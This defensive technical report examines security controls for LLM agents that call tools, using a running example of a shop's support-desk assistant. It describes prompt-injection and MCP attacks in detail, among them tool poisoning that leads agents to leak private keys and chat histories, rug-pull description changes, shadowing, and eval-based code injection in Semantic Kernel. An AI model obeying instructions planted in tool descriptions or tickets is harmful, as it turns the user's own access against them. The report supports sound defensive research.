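# Security controls for tool use by LLM agents: what each one stops and who should supply it

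## How an agent framework turns model output into actions

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An LLM agent is a program that lets the model act by calling tools, which are functions that read files, query databases, send messages or run code. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, as many times as the task needs. An agent framework, such as LangChain or Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, is a software library that passes the model's requests to the tools and the tools' results back to the model. If the framework doesn't check what it passes, anyone who can influence the model or the tools can influence what the agent does.

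Suppose a shop's engineer sets up an assistant for the support desk and gives it three tools. `read_ticket` returns the text of a customer's complaint, `look_up_customer` returns a customer's name, address and order history, and `send_email` sends a message to any address. An employee then types "Deal with ticket 4182."

### The agent loop

Before the model can use a tool, the engineer must register the function with the framework by giving its name, a description in ordinary English and its parameters. The parameters are usually written as a JSON Schema, a standard format for specifying which fields a piece of data must have and their types. For `send_email`, they might be an address and a body. The framework sends the three definitions to the model as text, along with the employee's request and the system prompt, which holds the engineer's standing instructions. According to OpenAI's *Function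 calling*, the company's models receive the tool definitions inside the system message, so a tool's description sits beside the engineer's own instructions.

The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names `read_ticket` and gives 4182 as the argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The framework takes the arguments from the request, runs the function, adds the result (the tool output) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. After reading the ticket, the model outputs a call to get the customer's record, then a call to send an email, and finally a closing line to the employee. LangChain's *create_agent* function, a typical implementation, repeats the cycle until a response contains no tool calls.

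The conversation grows with each pass. By the time the model writes the email, its input is one long sequence containing the system prompt, the tool definitions, the employee's request, the ticket and the customer's record. *Agent Loop*, which describes another framework, Strands Agents, attributes the loop's power to this accumulation. That is fair, since an agent that no longer had the ticket could not answer it. But the accumulation also lets a sentence in the ticket influence every later step.

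### Who writes each part

Five parties have a hand in the assistant.

| Party | What it writes or configures | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | The model and the format of its tool calls; sometimes also hosted tools such as web search | The model that reads the ticket |
| Framework builder, such as LangChain | The loop, its default limits, and the points where other code can inspect or block a call | The library that runs the three functions |
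| Protocol maintainer | The message formats and rules for programs that offer tools to agents | The format in which an outside company could offer `send_email` |
| Tool provider | A tool's name, description, parameters and code | Whoever wrote each of the three functions |
| Application developer | The choice of model and tools, the system prompt, the credentials and any tighter limits | The shop's engineer |

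One person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves functions that application developers defined themselves. These developers at least know where the tool's description and code came from, which they may not know for a tool from outside.

### Tools from outside: the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Suppose the shop gets `send_email` from an outside company that runs an MCP server. The shop's application, the "host" in MCP's terms, opens a client to communicate with the server. The client sends a `tools/list` message and receives the tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a parameter schema. A definition may also include annotations, the provider's hints about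 how the tool behaves, such as that it only reads data. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and the arguments. The list can change over time, so the model may later receive a different description from the one the engineer read.

The server receives little of the context behind a request. The Model Context Protocol architecture keeps the full conversation with the host, and servers should not be able to read it. Since the July 2026 revision, there are also no protocol-level sessions, so each request travels on its own, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post. This keeps the shop's tickets private from the email company, but the company receives an address and a body and cannot tell whether the employee wanted that email or a stranger's ticket prompted it, which only the host has the information to check.

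The protocol's rules don't quite reflect this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) follows the convention of technical standards, using MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, check results before the model reads them, set timeouts and keep logs. This split is awkward if the shop is worried about the server. However, clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) points out.

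According to an individual's draft on MCP security at the IETF, the internet standards body, the host relies on the server to limit what its tools do, while the server relies on the host to send arguments that come from vetted inputs. Both assumptions often fail.

### Where the shop's assistant trusts without checking

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls it "trust inheritance" when a component accepts an earlier component's output without checking it. The shop's assistant, as described so far, does this in at least four places.

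The framework accepts tool descriptions from whoever wrote them. If the email company hid an extra instruction in the description of `send_email`, an attack called tool poisoning, the framework would pass that instruction to the model with the rest of the description.

The framework also accepts the model's arguments as they stand. `send_email` uses whatever address and body the model fills in, and `look_up_customer` returns the record for whatever customer number the model supplies, whoever the record belongs to. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before execution.

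The framework adds tool outputs directly to the conversation. The ticket is the obvious risk because a stranger wrote it. If customers fill in their own names and delivery addresses, strangers also wrote parts of the customer record, even though it comes from the shop's own database.

The framework keeps running for as long as the model keeps outputting tool calls, usually up to some limit. That limit can be very high. LangChain sets a default of 9,999 steps and advises developers to lower it in production.

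Any support desk would want these three tools, and none of them is much of a concern by itself. The danger comes from combining them, because together they give the assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term they borrow from the programmer Simon Willison. No single tool provider can see this problem, because the risk depends on which other tools share the session.

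### Indirect prompt injection

Now a stranger opens a ticket about a late parcel. The ticket also contains instructions for the assistant to look up a different customer and email out that customer's details. The employee doesn't notice them and asks the assistant to deal with the ticket. The model reads the instructions and may follow them.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against real systems, including the GPT-4 version of Bing's chat. The paper noted that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Attackers can place the instructions in almost any kind of content, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*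 (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists documents, web pages, emails, code repositories and tool results.

A model can't simply ignore instructions that turn up in a ticket, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes the ticket as well as the system prompt. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sets the structure of the command before the user's input is added, so the database can't interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C calls such systems "inherently confusable".

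Model developers label text with special markers that show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each source different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activations reflect those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested text whose style and label disagreed. For one model, user-style text scored 99.7% "user" under a user label and 87.6% "user" under a tool label, with only 9.3% for "tool". The model's internal representation of who was speaking therefore depended mostly on the text's style.

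The measured confusion also correlated with behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This fits the paper's other evidence and suggests that a label is one cue among several, and that an attacker controls the others.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation between them. The proof doesn't rule out making attacks rarer, and it doesn't cover designs that enforce the separation. OpenAI also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

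### What the attacker can and cannot do

Whether a control works depends heavily on what the attacker can do. The attacker in this report controls some content that the agent will read, or some tool that it can call, but cannot change the application's code. For the shop, the attacker could be anyone who can open a ticket, the email company, or someone who has broken into the email company. This definition excludes a dishonest engineer at the shop, who could remove the controls.

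*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similar attacker who also knows which defences are in place and can try again. Repeated attempts matter a great deal on a support desk, where an attacker can freely open new tickets. The paper cites results for an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred.

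They also assume that the user's request is trustworthy, though they admit this can be wrong. The assumption would be wrong at the shop whenever the employee pasted a customer's message into the request.

### Four tests for a control

A single ranking of controls for tool use would hide most of their important differences, but four questions separate them reasonably well. Does the control still work when an attacker has fooled the model? How many of the weaknesses does it cover? How much does it reduce utility, meaning the number of legitimate tasks the agent can complete? Who can deploy it?

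Controls fall into two kinds. Some rely on a model's judgement, such as a warning in the system prompt, training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs, or a second model that screens text for attacks. These can make successful attacks much rarer, but injected instructions can still mislead the models they rely on, including the screening model. Other controls are code outside the model that permits or refuses an action regardless of why the model requested it. David C and the MCP maintainers recommend emphasizing this second kind. LangChain tells its users that some policies "can't live in a prompt".

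Code of this kind is only as good as the policy written into it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most such defences mainly against fixed lists of attacks, which made many model-based defences look stronger than they were.

The shop might want the assistant to write only to the customer who opened the ticket. The engineer could put this rule in the system prompt, but text in a ticket could persuade the model to ignore it. Or the engineer could delete the address parameter from `send_email` and have the code fill in the address from the ticket's record. The model then couldn't supply a different address, even if it were fooled. OpenAI already advises developers, in its general guidance on defining functions, not to make the model fill in arguments that their code knows.

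The second version passes the first test but stops fewer attacks than it appears to. If the attacker opened the ticket, the permitted address is the attacker's own, and the assistant can still send another customer's record there. To prevent that, the engineer also has to restrict `look_up_customer` to the ticket's owner. Neither change stops an endless loop. Restricting the address also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer forward a complaint to the warehouse. A framework builder could give every agent a place to put such a check, but only the shop's engineer knows which address belongs to ticket 4182.

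## Tool registration: which tools the model can see and who checked them

An outside company's `send_email` tool can influence the shop's assistant before the model calls it. The tool's definition is in the model's input for every ticket, so whoever wrote the definition can affect tickets that have nothing to do with email.

### Why a description works as an instruction

A tool's registration includes the name, description and parameters that the model reads, and the function that runs when the model calls the tool (Li, Cui and colleagues, *Les Dissonances*, NDSS security conference, February 2026). The model never sees the function's code and chooses a tool based on what its author wrote about it, so a false description can get a tool chosen as easily as a true one.

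An MCP tool definition can also include a title meant for display to people. The user may see only this title, two or three words long, while the model reads several paragraphs.

Even a harmless tool's description contains instructions. LangChain's tool for Yahoo's financial news has a note that the input should be a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, and the tool fails if the model ignores it. Li and colleagues found more forceful phrases, such as "ALWAYS USE THIS", in the descriptions of popular, harmless tools. So a framework can't simply train or prompt the model to disregard instructions in descriptions, and a filter that looks for commanding language will flag many harmless tools.

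Microsoft's incident response team recommends treating a tool description as part of the system prompt and reviewing changes to it just as carefully. This standard is demanding but seems right, because connecting to an MCP server can amount to letting another company edit the system prompt whenever it likes.

### Tool poisoning

The security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Its researchers built a server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read the user's configuration file and private keys and send their contents in an extra parameter. When the researchers connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent followed the instructions. Cursor showed a confirmation dialog for the call, but the dialog hid part of the arguments, including the stolen key.

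The malicious server had no access to the user's files, but the tool description was enough to make the agent use its own access on the attacker's behalf.

A poisoned description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. In *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes one that has no effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker. An engineer who tried the tool for an afternoon might see nothing wrong.

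*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning weaknesses in 5.5% of them. It also cites MCPTox, a set of 1,312 malicious test cases built on 45 real servers. Among the 20 agents tested, the highest attack success rate was 72.8%, and the highest refusal rate was under 3%. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the MCPTox results are a poor guide to how current models would do.

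### Definitions that change after approval

A week after its notice, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack against WhatsApp in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent was connected to two servers, a trusted one for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and the attacker's own. The attacker's server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day, and the user approved it.

The second time the server started, it supplied a new description for the same fact-of-the-day tool. This description contained instructions to send WhatsApp messages to a different number and include the user's chat history. The agent followed them when the user next sent a message, so the history left through WhatsApp itself and the fact-of-the-day tool never had to run.

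The user still had to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the text "Hi", with the chat history out of view to the right. Invariant Labs also points out that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have stopped the attack, because the server only supplied text.

People in the field call this a "rug pull". Microsoft describes how one could happen in a finance department, but names no victim. A team connects its agent to an outside service that checks the bank details on invoices, and the team's service owner approves it. Later, a developer at the service updates the tool, adding instructions to its description without changing its name or summary. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them with its request. Every step uses a tool the team approved and data the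 analyst is allowed to see, so the attack may not trigger an alert.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that supports change notices SHOULD send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. The protocol's rules for tools don't require the client to ask for approval again after a change. Notices are also a weak safeguard against a malicious server, which can withhold them.

In *Why MCP security is different*, Christian Schneider notes that the operator of a remote server can change tool descriptions at any time, while a server installed as a package changes only when the user installs an update. The update gives someone a chance to review what changed, though Schneider says few people do.

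### One tool that redirects another

The WhatsApp attack also relied on a weakness that Invariant Labs calls shadowing, in which one tool's description can change how the model uses another. In an earlier test, Invariant's researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server whose only tool was for adding numbers. That tool's description contained a false rule about where emails had to go. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

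The shop could face this attack if it added, say, a parcel-tracking tool from a stranger. Reviewing `send_email` again wouldn't help, because that tool wouldn't have changed. But the engineer who deleted the address parameter and had the code fill in the address would be safe from this attack, because the model would have no address to alter.

Li and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need such a blatant instruction. They wrote a tool described as converting company names into stock tickers, which the Yahoo news tool needs. Agents called it just before the news tool, even though their model, GPT-4o mini, could supply the tickers without it. Once called, such a tool can collect data through its arguments, for example by requiring the user's home address, supposedly to check a location. It can also corrupt data by returning a wrong value for the next tool to use. In one run, an agent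 looking for Netflix's share price ended up with Nike's ticker.

To see how many real tools an attacker could exploit this way, the researchers built a program called Chord. It takes an existing tool, has GPT-4o write a malicious companion for it, and runs an agent on tasks that call for the original. They collected 281 tools from the LangChain and Llama-Index frameworks and ran 66 of them, leaving out tools that needed paid accounts or elaborate setups. Chord ran five rounds with companions designed to run before the original and five with companions designed to run after it.

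Agents called the companion alongside 50 of the 66 tools. Companions harvested data in 48 cases and corrupted it in 45.

A tool counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in just one of five rounds, so the totals may overstate the risk, but most of these attacks succeeded more often than that. Among the vulnerable tools in each framework, the median success rate for getting a companion tool called before the original was 100%. Corrupting data was harder, but the attack still worked in at least two of five rounds on half of the tools vulnerable to it.

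The larger caveat is that every test began with the malicious tool already installed and tailored to its target. The study measures what happens after a bad tool gets in and does not measure how often that happens. Li and colleagues argue that getting one in is easy enough, because LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole toolkits rather than single tools, and outside contributors write many of the available tools. They also found that the existing protections they tested were ineffective against the attacks.

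Reviewers can't reliably catch malicious tools by reading their descriptions, because those descriptions can be accurate. A malicious tool that converts company names to tickers, for example, may do exactly that for months.

### How seven clients handled poisoned tools

Applications that connect to MCP servers could check tool definitions before the model reads them. Huang and colleagues tested seven such clients in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious server and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They rated a result "safe" if the client prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

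| Client | Model | Read private files | Log the user's tool use | Create a deceptive link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, on default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
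| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. That is better than the MCPTox figures would suggest, but the clients were responsible for only some of the safe results. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue protected the private files because the model refused to read them. Model refusals also account for the four safe results against remote scripts. Gemini CLI and Claude Code avoided the deceptive link because they run in a text terminal, which couldn't display it. Five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions when registering tools, and the other two checked them only in part.

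These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Huang and colleagues write that they used the same model everywhere except in Gemini CLI, but their list of versions, reflected in the table, shows that the other clients' models also differed. Cursor's four failures could therefore be due to the client, its models or both. The two unsafe results for remote scripts are also hard to compare with the rest, because Cursor and Cline ran the script after being explicitly told to.

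The journal version, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), cautions that "safe" means only that a client resisted these particular attacks. All seven products have also had a year to change since they were tested. The more lasting finding is that most of them left the decision to the model, a control that stops working once an attacker has fooled the model.

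### An internal function exposed by mistake

A tool registration can be unsafe even when nobody malicious has touched it. Microsoft's researchers found a serious flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-25592, in the company's own framework, Semantic Kernel.

Semantic Kernel includes a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it can't access the host, the machine that runs the agent. The plugin also has upload and download functions, which run on the host, so that developers can move files in and out of the sandbox.

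In the framework's .NET version, a programmer had accidentally marked the download helper, `DownloadFileAsync`, with the attribute `[KernelFunction]`, which registers a function as a tool. The framework therefore offered the helper and its parameters to the model. One parameter, `localFilePath`, set where on the host the downloaded file would be saved, and no code checked that path.

A prompt injection could now make the model create a malicious program inside the sandbox, where it was harmless, and then call the helper to save it on the host. If the model saved it in the Windows startup folder, the program would run the next time the user signed in. The sandbox worked throughout, but the framework let the model bypass it by calling the helper.

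Microsoft removed the attribute so that the model could no longer see the helper. This alone stopped the attack, because only the developer's own code could then call the function. Microsoft also added path validation for developers who do call it. The new check resolves the full path, so that an indirect path can't disguise the destination, and compares it with an allowlist of folders. Versions of the .NET kit before 1.71.0 have the flaw.

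The upload helper had a similar problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so a tricked model could copy private keys into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar protections to this helper, but developers have to turn them on.

Removing the registration was the more important fix, because a model can't supply a path to a function it can't call. Path validation requires someone to anticipate which folders are dangerous or permitted. The application developer had little chance of catching the mistake, because the helper came in a plugin from the framework builder. A framework could make such mistakes easier to catch by showing the developer the final list of tools or requiring the developer to name each one.

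### What a signature proves

The natural first step with outside tools is to accept them only from known publishers. Microsoft advises companies to keep an allowlist of approved MCP publishers and servers, and to require a named owner for each outside server before anyone uses it in production. A registry, a catalogue from which developers obtain tools, could do some of this vetting for everyone, but registries vary a lot. Li and colleagues report that Hugging Face lets developers publish tools without vetting, and that the review guidelines for other tool collections aren't specialised in security. One marketplace lists more than 18,000 MCP servers, so it's unlikely that anyone carefully reviews them all by hand.

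A digital signature can tie a tool's definition to its publisher. The publisher signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. In *MCP Tool Poisoning and Codex CLI* (2026), Daniel Vaughan points to ETDI, a proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler that addresses changed definitions and "tool squatting", in which an impostor poses as a trusted tool.

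Suppose the email company signs the definition of `send_email`, and the shop's client finds the signature valid. The definition therefore came from someone with the company's key, and nobody altered it on the way. This rules out an impostor without the key, but not a dishonest company, a dishonest employee with access to the key, or an intruder who stole it. The malicious update in Microsoft's finance example came from a developer at the approved service and would probably have had a valid signature. The faulty version of Semantic Kernel probably would have too, because it came from Microsoft.

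Signing a tool's definition also doesn't prevent the code behind it from changing. A remote server can later run different code under the same description, and Li and colleagues note that an attacker can keep all the logic for corrupting data on the server, where no reviewer of the tool will find it.

Signatures are still useful because the shop can use them after an attack to identify which publisher to stop trusting. But a valid signature justifies letting the model use a tool only to the extent that the publisher is honest and competent.

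### Pinning a definition

In its first notice, Invariant Labs recommended a more direct defence against changed definitions. When the engineer approves a tool, the client stores a hash of the tool's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes at all. Every time the server sends its list of tools, the client computes the hash again and passes the definition to the model only if the two hashes match. Otherwise, the client holds the tool back, shows the engineer the old and new text, and asks for approval again.

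This would have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration when the attacker's server started for the second time. It works no matter how persuasive the new description is, because the description never reaches the model.

The hash has to cover everything the model reads. Li and colleagues requested private data through the description of an argument, which a client would miss if it pinned only the tool's main description. The client also has to compute the hash from the definition it receives. Some toolkits fetch their descriptions from a server when they start, so the package's code could still match its pin while the model received new instructions.

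Pinning preserves whatever the engineer approved, including a description that was malicious from the start. The dormant description from Trail of Bits would pass every comparison, as would the helpful ticker converter. Honest companies also update their tools, and if the shop's engineer has to approve a reworded sentence every week, the engineer will probably start approving changes without reading them, including a malicious one.

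The comparison is the same for every application, so it makes sense for framework builders to write it once and turn it on by default. Judging whether a new description is acceptable is harder to centralise because it requires knowledge of the application. The shop's engineer, for example, knows that an email tool shouldn't request order histories.

### Separate names and shorter lists

Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, or an impostor may offer a second `send_email`. The Model Context Protocol recommends that tool names be unique within a server, but doesn't require them to be unique across servers. It suggests that clients put a server identifier in front of each tool's name. The client needs to assign this identifier itself, because one server can copy the name another gives itself.

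Separate names, or namespaces, ensure that a call goes to the intended server, but they don't prevent shadowing. In both of Invariant Labs' shadowing attacks, the malicious description already referred to the victim's tool by a prefixed name. As long as the model reads all the descriptions together, any of them can mention any tool.

Showing the model fewer tools gives more protection. Microsoft advises developers to turn off the setting that allows every tool on an MCP connection and enable only the ones an agent needs. If the shop's assistant is handling a complaint that doesn't require an email, the framework can leave `send_email` out of the model's input, along with any instructions in its description. The framework should also refuse calls to tools it hasn't shown, because a model that has been tricked can still output their names.

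This control limits the damage from all the failures above, including the exposed helper in Semantic Kernel, if the developer selects individual functions rather than whole plugins. It also makes the agent somewhat less useful, because an agent with a short list of tools will sometimes be unable to finish a task. LangChain recommends importing full toolkits so that an agent can choose the most suitable tool and continue when one is unavailable.

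The choice of tools must also be beyond the attacker's influence. If a model reads all the descriptions to decide which tools are relevant, a poisoned description can affect that decision too. Li and colleagues found that wording alone can make a difference. When they offered Qwen2.5 both Google's search tool and a malicious one that advertised fast responses, the model picked the malicious tool for all 30 queries. A fixed list for each kind of task avoids this, but only the application developer can draw it up. Even a short list will include the poisoned tool if the task needs it.

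### Why "read-only" is only a claim

MCP's annotations can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems. It would be convenient if a client could run read-only tools automatically and ask the user before running the others.

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), the Model Context Protocol post that warned about servers mislabelling their tools, explains why trusting providers' labels is unsafe as a general rule. If a provider gives no annotations, the client should assume the worst: that the tool may change or destroy things, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. A provider's labels can therefore only make a client less cautious, which is what a dishonest provider wants.

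When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. They compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give a hint, based on the information it has about the server. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably skip confirmation for tools its staff have labelled read-only. According to the post, most clients don't make such distinctions and trust any server the user has installed.

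Hungerford and colleagues usefully suggest asking whether a new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint still helps if some servers get it wrong. An annotation is a contract if safety depends on it being true, and something else then has to enforce it, such as the authorisation system or the environment in which the tool runs.

Even a truthful label can mislead. `look_up_customer` really is read-only, and it still supplies the private data in the shop's lethal trifecta.

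To make sure `look_up_customer` can't change a customer's record, the shop's engineer can have it connect to the database through a read-only account. The database will then refuse any change, no matter what the tool's provider claimed or how the model calls the tool.

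## Tool arguments: model output passed to code, shells and databases

A read-only database account stops `look_up_customer` from changing anything, but a stranger's ticket can still influence which customer number the model passes to it.

After studying the flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft concluded that developers must treat any parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. The model usually writes what the employee wanted, but the tool receives only the finished argument, and a customer number that came from an injected instruction looks like any other. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes tests on six frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, in which attackers could dictate a tool call and its arguments, and the framework would run it.

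### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. He warns that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, but his warning is about text going into a model. Tool arguments come out of the model and go to a database, a shell or a Python interpreter, and programmers already know how to keep data separate from commands in all three. A parameterised query protects the shop's database equally well whether a model supplies the customer number or a visitor types it into a web form.

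The comparison fails if the model writes the whole command. On a website, a programmer writes the query and the visitor supplies only a value. If the shop gave its assistant a tool that ran any SQL query, parameterised queries would not help, because there would be no fixed query to protect.

Parameterisation also fails when a value is harmless to the database but wrong for the task. A parameterised query guarantees that the database treats 773120 as a customer number, but it will return that customer's record even if the number came from a stranger's ticket.

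### A hotel search that could run code

Besides the exposed download helper, Microsoft's researchers found another serious flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030. They built a hotel-finding agent to demonstrate it. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city.

The tool searched an in-memory vector store, which finds the records closest in meaning to a request. The framework first filtered the records by inserting the model's text into a line of Python that compared the text with each hotel's city. It ran that line with `eval`, which executes text as code.

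The framework didn't sanitize the text before inserting it, so a prompt injection could get the model to supply code instead of a city, and the framework would run that code on the agent's host machine. The researchers needed only one prompt to start a program there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.9 out of 10.

The framework's developers had anticipated the danger. Before running a filter, the framework parsed it into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and accepted it only if it was a single short function. It also rejected any filter containing a name on a blocklist of dangerous ones, and ran the rest with Python's built-in functions removed. The researchers still got code past these defenses, partly because the blocklist was incomplete. Microsoft calls blocklists "inherently fragile" in a language like Python, which offers many ways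 to reach the same operation.

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package repaired the flaw with four layers of checks:

1. The filter may contain only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values.
2. It may call only functions on an approved list.
3. It may not use certain attributes that lead into Python's internals.
4. The only name it may refer to directly is its own parameter, which stands for the record under examination.

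Only the third layer is a blocklist. The others describe what a search filter needs and refuse everything else.

The hotel agent did not need `eval`. The framework builder could have written an ordinary comparison that checked each hotel's city against the model's text without treating that text as code. The builder presumably chose `eval` because it lets developers write more flexible filters, and the repair keeps some of that flexibility.

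Spring AI, a framework for Java, had a related problem. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) describes code that translated search filters into the query languages of vector stores without properly escaping the values, so a value could alter the query. The flaw affected only applications that passed user-supplied input as a filter. Eleven days later, Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) reported that an attacker could use document identifiers in a similar way to destroy data. In both frameworks, the unsafe code belonged to the framework builder, and the application developer's main remedy was to upgrade.

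### Why an allowlist is the sounder design

A developer can write an allowlist for a hotel search knowing only what the search needs, but a blocklist for Python has to cover every dangerous thing the language can do, including anything a later version adds.

Omissions are also easier to notice in an allowlist than in a blocklist, because they stop legitimate searches from working and somebody complains. A gap in a blocklist disrupts nothing until an attacker finds it.

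Filters for shell commands have the same weakness. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026) reports that the command filter in the AG2 framework did not block some characters that let an attacker add further commands. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the filters in those ten agents could be bypassed because they inspect a command's text before the shell reinterprets and runs it.

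An allowlist of program names gives limited protection unless it also covers the programs' options, because many ordinary programs have options that delete files or start other programs.

### How many flaws depend on the model

Many flaws in AI software have nothing to do with a model's output. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these from the ones that do. They define an "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability as a software vulnerability triggered by the action of an LLM, so an attacker can't exploit it without involving the model. They put other flaws in LLM-based systems into an "LLM-ecosystem" group, such as a model file that runs malicious code when someone loads it, before the model produces any output.

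The researchers started with 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Five of the researchers reviewed the records and found 41 in-the-loop flaws and 75 ecosystem flaws. The rest were unrelated to LLMs, so an agent also needs ordinary software security. Just over half of the 41 in-the-loop flaws were rated "critical", a larger share than in either comparison group, although the paper's abstract and main text give different figures for the gap.

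They then tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws. They paired five repair tools, such as OpenHands and SWE-agent, with four models, for 20 configurations. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's legitimate functions working. The last column below pools the paper's results across all 20.

| What happens to the model's output | In-the-loop flaws | Repair attempts that succeeded |
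|---|---|---|
| The software runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 | 34% |
| The software runs it as a database query | 7 | 12% |
| It selects a tool or supplies arguments for a privileged action | 7 | 10% |
| The software displays it as HTML, Markdown or other rich content | 4 | 8% |
| The software parses it or uses it to decide which function to run | 3 | 55% |

On average, a configuration repaired 25.8% of the in-the-loop flaws, compared with about 37% of the ecosystem flaws. The best configuration, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Newer models would probably do better. The categories are small, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

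Part of the difficulty may be that the in-the-loop flaws needed bigger repairs. The developers' own fixes changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the ecosystem flaws. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left it open to attack.

A failed repair to LlamaIndex, an agent framework, shows why it matters where a check is placed. LlamaIndex ran SQL written by a model, and a malicious query could make the database create files. A repair agent tried to fix this by searching each query for dangerous keywords, but its filter also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers had fixed the problem with a SQLite feature that permits or refuses each action a query would perform. This blocked the dangerous action however the query was worded, and still allowed ordinary reads.

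### A gap in the research

Researchers have studied how attackers mislead models far more than what happens to the resulting tool calls. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 56 covered flaws in how agents take in text, such as prompt injection, and four covered flaws in how agents act, which include tool misuse and code injection. Papers focused on attacks outnumbered those focused on defences by 3.9 to 1.

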